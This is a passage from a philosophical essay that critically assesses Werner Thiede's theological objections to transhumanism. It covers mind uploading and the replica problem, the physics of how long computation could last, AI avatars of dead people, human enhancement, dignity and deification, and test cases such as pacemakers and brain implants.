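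The same difficulty arises with computers. Suppose a company scans Anna's brain and runs the scan on two machines, as programs B and C. Both remember Anna's childhood and say they are Anna. Within a minute they have had different experiences, so they are two different individuals. If Anna were identical with both, B would be identical with C, which is false. Nothing favours one over the other, so Anna is neither. If the company had run only B, the process connecting Anna with B would have been the same. It would be odd if her survival depended on whether a technician had also switched on a second machine.

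Some philosophers accept that odd result and say that Anna survives as B as long as no other candidate is equally good. But if the scan leaves her unharmed, Anna herself, still lying in the scanner, is a better candidate than B.

Gradual replacement is harder for Thiede to answer. Suppose surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same work, and she talks with them throughout. Nobody makes a second Anna, so "replica" is the wrong word for this case, and there is no obvious moment at which she stops existing. Thiede could return to his first argument and claim that her consciousness fades as the neurons go, although she would still say she felt fine. Or he could claim that her soul departs at some point, but then he would need to explain why God's bond with her should depend on what her neurons are made of.

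Derek Parfit would have accepted that the scanned copy is someone else but questioned whether that matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a machine that records and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. Parfit held that psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, is what we rightly care about in survival, and the duplicate has it. If two duplicates arrive, the traveller is neither of them, but Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. Gasser's view is similar. Jansen and Klein report that he finds strict identity hard to preserve in some scenarios but considers psychological continuity realistic and probably enough to satisfy the human wish to go on existing.

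Parfit's view weakens Thiede's argument, but it also means that Anna would be paying for someone who remembers her life, which is less than the company's brochure promised. Even that connection would weaken over very long periods, and after a million years of change the mind may share no memories or aims with the one that was scanned.

Thiede also has a reason to reject Parfit's view. If eternal life is communion with God, it depends on God's love for a particular person, and that love doesn't transfer to a duplicate. A mother who lost her son would not get him back by meeting someone exactly like him, even if she never noticed the difference.

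### Whether God makes replicas too

Other Christians have applied the word "replica" to the resurrection, though Thiede does not. In *Death and Eternal Life* (1976), John Hick imagines a man who vanishes in one city while an exact "replica" with all his memories appears in another. Hick thinks we would call this the same man. In a second case, the man dies and leaves a corpse, and the replica appears elsewhere. In a third, the replica appears in another world, which God has prepared for the dead. Hick thinks it would still be reasonable to call him the same man, as long as God makes only one replica.

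By Thiede's standard, Hick's resurrected man would be someone else. God's description of him would be more accurate than an engineer's, but accuracy doesn't make a copy the same person. Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher who doesn't believe in an immaterial soul, made this point in 1978 using the example of a manuscript written by Augustine. If fire destroyed the manuscript and God later made a perfect duplicate, it would not be the one Augustine wrote, because his hand never touched the new pages.

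Thiede can reject the computer replica without also rejecting the resurrection because, in his view, a sleeping soul connects the dead Anna with the risen one. An upload that began as a scan has no such connection.

Theologians who teach total death have other answers. Eberhard Jüngel, in *Tod* (1971), expects God to make eternal the life that a person lived between birth and death. God would preserve that life itself and so wouldn't need a copy. But then nothing further seems to happen to the dead, which is poor comfort to the parents of a child who lived for two days. The physicist and Anglican priest John Polkinghorne thought that God remembers the pattern that made up a person and will embody it again in the new creation. This is close to uploading, except that God would do it, and it invites the same objection.

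Others answer that the risen Anna is Anna because God calls her by name, which an engineer has no authority to do. But a defender of uploading who believes in God could say that God might choose to address the program as Anna. Nobody could check whether God had done so, and on this view the replica argument alone would no longer count against uploading.

### How long a computer could last

Thiede's third and simplest argument is that, according to science, digital technology has only a limited future, because our planet will perish, then our galaxy, and in the end probably the universe. In the 2023 essay he adds that the Bible and natural science agree about this, quoting Luke 21:33, "Heaven and earth will pass away."

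The Sun grows about ten per cent brighter every billion years, so the Earth will probably lose its oceans within one or two billion years. In about five billion years the Sun will begin to swell into a red giant, and it will probably swallow the Earth about two or three billion years later. People or machines could move to other stars, but even the smallest stars, which burn for trillions of years, will have gone out by about 100 trillion years from now.

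In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson tried to show that life could continue forever. He assumed that a creature thinks at a rate proportional to its temperature *T* but uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*². If *T* falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is time, its total thinking is the integral of 1/*t*, which grows without limit, while its total energy use is the integral of 1/*t*², which stays finite. Such a creature could not get rid of its waste heat fast enough, so Dyson proposed that it hibernate for longer and longer periods while it cooled, which would still allow it infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy.

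In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Frank Tipler argued that the universe will collapse and that the collapse will supply unlimited energy for computing. Computers in the universe's last age could then perform infinitely many operations in a finite time, and some of these operations would simulate everyone who had ever lived. Thiede mentions Tipler in a footnote, as a symptom of the flight into virtual worlds and as an example of theology turned into physics. He does not discuss the calculation, although it directly answers the claim that every computer has a limited future. By Thiede's standard, the people in Tipler's simulation would be replicas of those who had died.

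In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which undermines both proposals. If this continues, the universe will not collapse. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman showed in 2000 that Dyson's creature would fail as well. With constant acceleration, space stays at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and the creature cannot cool below that. Because each thought then uses at least a fixed amount of energy, and most of the matter in the universe has moved out of reach, the creature can have only finitely many thoughts.

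Tipler answered that future civilisations could stop the acceleration by annihilating matter, but few physicists have accepted this idea. Measurements published in 2024 and 2025 by the DESI project, which maps galaxies, hint that the acceleration may be weakening, but this is still far short of the collapse that Tipler's theory requires. "Guaranteed" is a little strong, but Thiede is probably right on present evidence.

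Even a tiny yearly risk of losing every copy would make an upload unlikely to last a billion years. If the risk from war, neglect or a corrupted file were one in a million each year, the average upload would last a million years. Its chance of lasting a billion would be about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros.

But the argument rules out only eternal life, not a very long one, and many transhumanists want no more than that. Someone with a fatal illness would hardly refuse a cure because the Sun will eventually burn out. Thiede can reply that he was arguing against immortality "in the religious sense", which he never understood as a large number of years. Against someone who only wants a longer life, he has to rely on his other two arguments.

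### The quarter-century and the avatars

In 2019, Thiede supported the promoters' 25-year forecast by citing, among other sources, the website of the 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011. The deadline of about 2045 has not arrived, but Itskov also set earlier ones. He planned for surgeons to move a living human brain into an artificial body between 2020 and 2025, and nobody did so in that period.

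Research on whole-brain emulation, the technical term for what uploading requires, has advanced, though more slowly than that. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with around half a billion connections. That November the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer, but they combined data from many mice, so the simulation did not reproduce any individual mouse's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simplified model of the fly's brain to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself.

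Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what the cells do, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. AI now does most of the cell tracing in brain scans, so progress may be faster over the next twenty years than it has been. Even so, uploading a person by 2045 would require solving several problems that researchers have not yet solved for a worm.

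Companies already sell something that looks like an uploaded mind. *Existenz jenseits des Körpers* (Meitzler, 2024) describes services that train an AI on a dead person's emails, chats, photographs and voice messages. The resulting avatar talks to the family and can say things the dead person never said but might have. A South Korean television programme showed a mother meeting a simulation of her seven-year-old daughter in a virtual park.

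An avatar of this kind imitates a person for other people, and it can do so without a brain scan or any inner life. Thiede conflates such avatars with uploaded minds when he speaks of souls on hard disks rising again as digital avatars. Some promoters do too. Landgrebe and Smith quote Martine Rothblatt, who thinks that a "mindfile" combined with suitable software would still be the same person. Thiede's replica argument applies most clearly to these avatars, because the company only ever had what the person left behind.

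Meitzler's research group in Tübingen asked people who work with the dying and bereaved, members of the public and software developers what they thought of services that simulate the dead. Most were sceptical, and their worries were about the living. They feared that the bereaved might never accept the loss, that cancelling the subscription could feel like a second death, or that a simulation's invented remarks might overwrite real memories.

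## Cyborgs, the superhuman and the hope of becoming God

Most transhumanist proposals would change people rather than copy them. A woman who takes an anti-ageing drug or has a chip implanted in her brain is still there afterwards, so Thiede cannot say that a replica has taken her place. His arguments against changing people are mostly in the 2023 essay.

### Preserved, raised up, cancelled

In the first half of that essay, Thiede discusses Hegel's three meanings of *aufgehoben* one by one, and he thinks all three describe what transhumanists do to the human being.

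Transhumanists preserve the human, because they regard themselves as heirs of Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment and support every science that promises to make people stronger, cleverer, healthier and happier. They also raise the human into a superhuman. Finally, they cancel the human, because anyone who wants to go beyond it must eventually leave it behind. Thiede quotes the technology researcher Armin Grunwald, who fears that future people may either live in a land of plenty with nothing left to do, or abdicate and accept that humans were a passing phase of evolution. Thiede thinks human freedom disappears either way.

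The scheme relies on a pun, and the three meanings of a German word cannot show that people who improve human beings will end by abolishing them. Hegel also thought that what is cancelled survives in what replaces it, so a Hegelian could say that the superhuman contains the human as an adult contains the child. Thiede needs separate evidence that improvement leads to abolition, and transhumanists provide some. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, in a passage quoted by Helmus (2023) in *Die Infragestellung des Leibes durch Technik*, describes how people could become posthuman by "making many smaller but cumulatively profound augmentations to a biological human", a process in which nobody would ever have to decide to abolish human beings.

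Thiede writes that some opponents of transhumanism link it to conspiracy myths, mostly without adequate sources, and that its problems are clear enough without these myths. But he does not always give adequate sources himself. In the same essay he says without a source that a fully digital world civilisation is supposed to arise under the influence of globally connected transhumanist parties and organisations. In 2019 he passed on a rumour from the website Pravda TV that the US military was secretly building an armed computer system called SkyNet.

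He also suspects that governments which promote digitalisation are adopting transhumanist philosophy along with it. *Transhumanismus und Digitalisierung* (2021), an article in a theological journal, is more careful. It argues that people with a reductive picture of the human being can use digital technology for transhumanist ends, but that the technology is not inherently tied to those ends and is compatible with belief in creation.

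### From the machine-man to *Homo Deus*

Thiede traces the idea of the superhuman from the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie through Nietzsche to *Homo Deus* by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *L'Homme machine* (1748), La Mettrie argued that human beings are machines. Thiede thinks this already anticipates the cyborg, with some justification, since La Mettrie wrote that a talking mechanical man no longer seemed impossible now that the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical flute player and duck. Nietzsche's Zarathustra tells his listeners to be silent about gods but says that they could create the superhuman (*Übermensch*). Sulzer (2022), in *Von Gottmenschen und Maschinensklaven*, quotes Harari's idea that humanity, having reached unprecedented prosperity and health, might next try to turn humans into gods.

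Nietzsche fits awkwardly as a forerunner of transhumanism, because his superhuman creates new values and has no special interest in a long life. Zarathustra despises the "last man", who has invented happiness and lives longest. In Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's *Designobjekt Mensch* (2018), Otto Hansmann calls the superhuman only a seeming prototype of transhumanism. Thiede himself had used Nietzsche on the critics' side in 2019, calling him a kind of digital prophet for attacking a science that accepts only what it can count and weigh.

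Harari forecasts more than he advocates. He presents his predictions as a way of discussing present choices, and the gods he has in mind resemble those of the Greeks more than the God of the Bible. Thiede's essay lists him among those who called for a halt to AI development in 2023.

This history matters to Thiede mainly because La Mettrie and Harari both abandon the idea of the soul. He quotes the theologian Ernst Troeltsch, who warned that without a religious and metaphysical principle, people might lose freedom and personality just when they boast of them most loudly. However, many materialists have defended human rights.

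In his 2015 radio talk, Thiede had described a change that he thinks is already under way. People used to say that God made them in his image, but now, he says, everything aims at *Maschinen-Ebenbildlichkeit*, likeness to the machine. People have to function and keep up with ever faster devices. In response, he quotes a paper from the Bavarian Lutheran church, according to which perfection belongs to God and people receive it through faith as an unearned gift. People repair a faulty machine or throw it away, but they don't forgive it. This complaint doesn't depend on a forecast about superhumans, but it applies just as much to an office where nobody has an implant.

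### Whose freedom, and better in what way

Transhumanists promise that people will be freer once technology has removed the limits of human nature. Thiede replies that freedom requires someone who is free. If something else has replaced the human being by then, the people who were promised this freedom will not be there to enjoy it.

This argument works against replacement but not against gradual change. A five-year-old cannot imagine the freedoms of a forty-year-old and would not want most of them, yet growing up does not cheat the child. Gasser (2019), in *Überwindung des Menschen?!*, also points out that serious transhumanists value freedom and reason for their own sake and hope to expand them.

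In the same essay, Thiede asks a better question. If people are to understand themselves as computers, who writes the programs? Suppose a man who hates his job has an implant that lets him adjust his own desires. He turns up his contentment and is afterwards glad that he did. His approval is not evidence that the change was good, because the device produced it. Göcke and Meier-Hamidi summarise a related concern of the theologian Katharina Klöcker, who thinks people are autonomous when they can make what they did not choose part of a life of their own. She fears that people who try to get rid of everything unchosen might make the human subject disappear and leave a biological puppet.

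Thiede also complains that transhumanists never say what "better" means. They consider present humans deficient and think further improvement is always possible, so future humans will be deficient too. Since no technology can outlast the world, nobody ever reaches perfection, and Thiede calls the whole effort comfortless.

Transhumanists do describe what they want. Helmus quotes Max More, who expects posthumans to be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and to have "more joy, less anger, or whatever changes each individual prefers". The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner likewise defends a purely formal idea of the good, which different people can fill in differently. So they leave the goal open on purpose. We can also know that it is better not to have dementia without knowing what the best possible state is. But if the changes affect what people prefer, as in the case of the contented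 man, those preferences are no longer an independent standard.

Endless improvement is not wrong in itself, at least for a Christian. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa taught that human perfection consists in never ceasing to grow in goodness, because God is infinite. Thiede could answer that God already loves the believer Gregory describes at every stage of this growth. His objection would then be to contempt for people as they are now, which he can support with his account of dignity.

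### Dignity without conditions

In the last part of the Giessen lecture, Thiede traces the idea of human dignity back to Cicero, who held that we differ from animals because we share in reason. Thiede takes this to mean the reason of humanity as a whole, so nobody's dignity depends on their intelligence. Christians connected this reason with the *logos*, the Word of God that became flesh in Jesus and enlightens everyone (John 1:9). In a footnote, Thiede adds that neither natural defects nor sin reduce a person's basic dignity, and that Christ secures it by making people his brothers and sisters.

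The German constitution calls human dignity inviolable, but Thiede thinks this conviction is weakening. He cites a 2003 legal commentary that no longer treated dignity as a moral value prior to all law. He believes would-be cyborgs add to the danger because they expect to find their true dignity in an improved nature, when they already have it as creatures.

If dignity comes from God in this way, a cyborg has as much of it as anyone else. Thiede can then only be arguing that people who admire the enhanced may come to look down on everyone else. Gasser suggests that public health insurance could cover some enhancements, to stop society from splitting into "superhumans" and "subhumans". That would help with the cost, but not with the pressure on someone who wants to stay as she is, since it is harder to refuse an upgrade that everyone else has.

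### God became human

Thiede argues that being human cannot be something to overcome, because God became human in Jesus Christ. Only a Christian could use this argument, which assumes that God would not unite himself forever with something that was only a stage on the way to something else.

But Christians also hope for a great change. Paul says that "we will all be changed" and that the mortal must put on immortality (1 Corinthians 15:51–53). God also accepted hunger, pain and death in Jesus, yet Christians expect to be rid of all three, so the incarnation cannot show that human life should stay as it is. Thiede has to distinguish human nature, which remains, from its present condition, which God will change. The Gospels give him some support, because the risen Jesus still has his wounds and eats fish. But a transhumanist can say that ageing is part of the present condition too.

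Thiede's answer is the Christian hope of deification (*theosis*). Athanasius said in effect, in the fourth century, that God became human so that humans might become God, and the title of Thiede's 2022 newspaper article reads like a reply. In the essay, Thiede says that God will perfect human beings by binding their nature to his own, "unmixed and yet unseparated". The Council of Chalcedon (451) used these words for the divine and human natures of Christ. Greek theologians compared such a union to iron in a fire, which glows and burns like the fire but is still iron. Deification in this sense fulfils human nature, whereas people who try to make themselves gods negate it. Thiede calls transhumanism a half-baked fiction of unbelief and impatience.

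Thiede stretches the Chalcedonian formula a little, since it described one person with two natures, whereas a deified human being remains a different person from God. The formula is still useful as a test of whether human nature survives the change. But some superhumans might pass that test, so Thiede also has to insist that deification is a gift. Gasser similarly suggests that people who want a life without death may be seeking *theosis* by the wrong means, as happened at the Fall.

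### Christians who welcome enhancement

Other Christians think that a gift from God can involve human work. Gasser gives two examples. Francis Bacon believed that the Fall had estranged people from both God and nature. He thought that only God could repair the relationship with God, but that people could repair their relationship with nature through experiments and machines. Teilhard de Chardin thought that technical improvements would help humanity grow together in love until it reached Omega, which he identified with Christ.

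The American theologian Ron Cole-Turner argued in *The New Genesis* (1993) that genetic engineering can be part of God's continuing work of creation. Members of the Christian Transhumanist Association go further and say that Christ calls them to work against illness, hunger, injustice and death. Even Luther taught that God feeds people through farmers and bakers, whom he called God's masks, and by the same reasoning God might give people longer lives through engineers.

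As a Lutheran, Thiede can reply that God uses human work to sustain this life but gives eternal life without it. Cole-Turner is closer to him here than one might expect. According to Göcke and Meier-Hamidi, Cole-Turner finds the call to go beyond oneself in both Christianity and transhumanism, but thinks transhumanists understand it as extending and improving the self they have, while Christians understand it as letting go of that self and hoping for a new one.

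The Catholic theologian Karl Rahner, whose definition of a person Thiede borrows in Giessen, was calmer about the prospect. As Gasser explains, Rahner held that human beings are free and have always shaped themselves, so their nature sets no fixed limit. He was cautious because of the doctrine of original sin. He called the Fall humanity's first self-manipulation, which nobody has been able to undo, and he warned against assuming that the next generation will correct our mistakes. His warning is a good reason to be careful with heritable genetic changes, for instance, and Thiede could make a stronger case with it than with the charge of impatience.

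### Carbon and silicon

Helmus thinks that theologians, who often accuse transhumanists of despising the body, overlook how varied the movement is. She adopts Sorgner's rough division of transhumanists into carbon-based and silicon-based. The carbon-based wing wants to improve the living body with drugs, genetic changes and implants, so it cannot give the body up. The silicon-based wing hopes for uploading. The theologian Philipp Stoellger counts the hope of leaving carbon behind as posthumanism and describes it as a bet that silicon lasts longer and that binary code works better than "the old synapses".

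Helmus adds that even advocates of mind uploading imagine having bodies. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a transplanted mind would still need a body, or at least the illusion of one, to stay sane.

Thiede is open to this criticism when he condemns transhumanism "in all its variants" and describes its goal as a mind freed from the constraints of the body. But his worries about cyborgs do not depend on that description, because he can say that endless optimisation is another way of refusing to accept the body one has. A man who spends every evening in the gym, for example, does not ignore his body, but he may never be content with it.

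Thiede has more trouble with Sorgner, who rejects utopias and wants only long health, well-being and the freedom to choose. Sorgner (2023) also denies that there is an untouched human being to protect. He thinks people are already cyborgs, because parents and culture give each child the "upgrade" of language. Thiede could answer that a word that covers both language and brain chips doesn't help distinguish them. Vogt (2023) sees a qualitative leap when people who used to adapt their surroundings to their needs begin to optimise themselves with technology.

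### Four operations

Since Thiede grants that AI has brought enormous progress in medicine, he can hardly object to every machine in the body. He does not list acceptable devices, so his arguments are worth testing on some cases.

A pacemaker literally makes its wearer a cyborg, and it postpones death. Arne Larsson, who received the first implanted one in 1958, lived for another 43 years and needed more than twenty devices. But none of Thiede's arguments count against pacemakers, because they meet a need, the wearer remains the same person, and nobody gets one to become more than human.

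A speech implant is a harder case for Thiede. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on Casey Harrell, whose speech had become very hard to understand because of the nerve disease ALS. Electrodes in his brain recorded signals as he tried to speak. A computer turned the signals into words with about 97 per cent accuracy and read them out in an imitation of his old voice. Such a device relieves severe isolation. But in the 2015 talk, Thiede mentioned attempts to read words from brain signals as a threat to the privacy of the soul, and quoted his church's belief in a "holy precinct" within each person that is open only to God. He could allow the implant because the patient wants others to hear him and decides what to say, but his approval would then depend on the patient's control over the device.

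Memory implants are still experimental. In 2018 an American team used electrodes to raise epilepsy patients' memory test scores by about a third. A healthy person would have no medical need for such an implant, so it would probably count as a luxury by the standard Thiede set in Giessen. There he also quoted Angela Merkel, who asked whether she would still be the same person if a chip in her brain helped her to think faster or better. A modest improvement in memory surely would not make her a different person.

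It is also unclear who counts as healthy. A seventy-year-old with a normal memory for her age might want the one she had at forty. Gasser thinks the distinction between therapy and enhancement cannot settle such cases, because no account of human nature is precise enough to define what is normal. Göcke and Meier-Hamidi report a more usable test from the theologian Johannes Grössl. Christians can accept an enhancement if people remain moral agents, can still form relationships with one another, and can still think of God and believe in his revelation. A memory implant could pass this test. Thiede's objection about likeness to the machine is his strongest here, since employers might soon expect everyone to remember as much as an implant allows. A law against such demands would partly answer it.

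Finally, suppose surgeons replace a woman's whole body except for her brain. She still thinks, loves and prays, so she can enjoy whatever freedom she gains. The incarnation need not count against the operation. Jennifer Thweatt appeals to it when she asks Christians to value the fragile body as part of who a person is, but Thiede wrote in 1997 that "flesh" in the Bible has less to do with matter than with being a creature. A woman with a titanium body, whose parts will wear out, is still a creature.

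Thiede would probably want to know why the patient had the surgery. If a fire had destroyed her body, he could hardly blame her. If she hoped never to die, he would say that she had mistaken a repair for salvation. The operation would be the same in both cases, so judging it by her motive could help a pastor talking to her, but not a committee deciding whether to allow the surgery.
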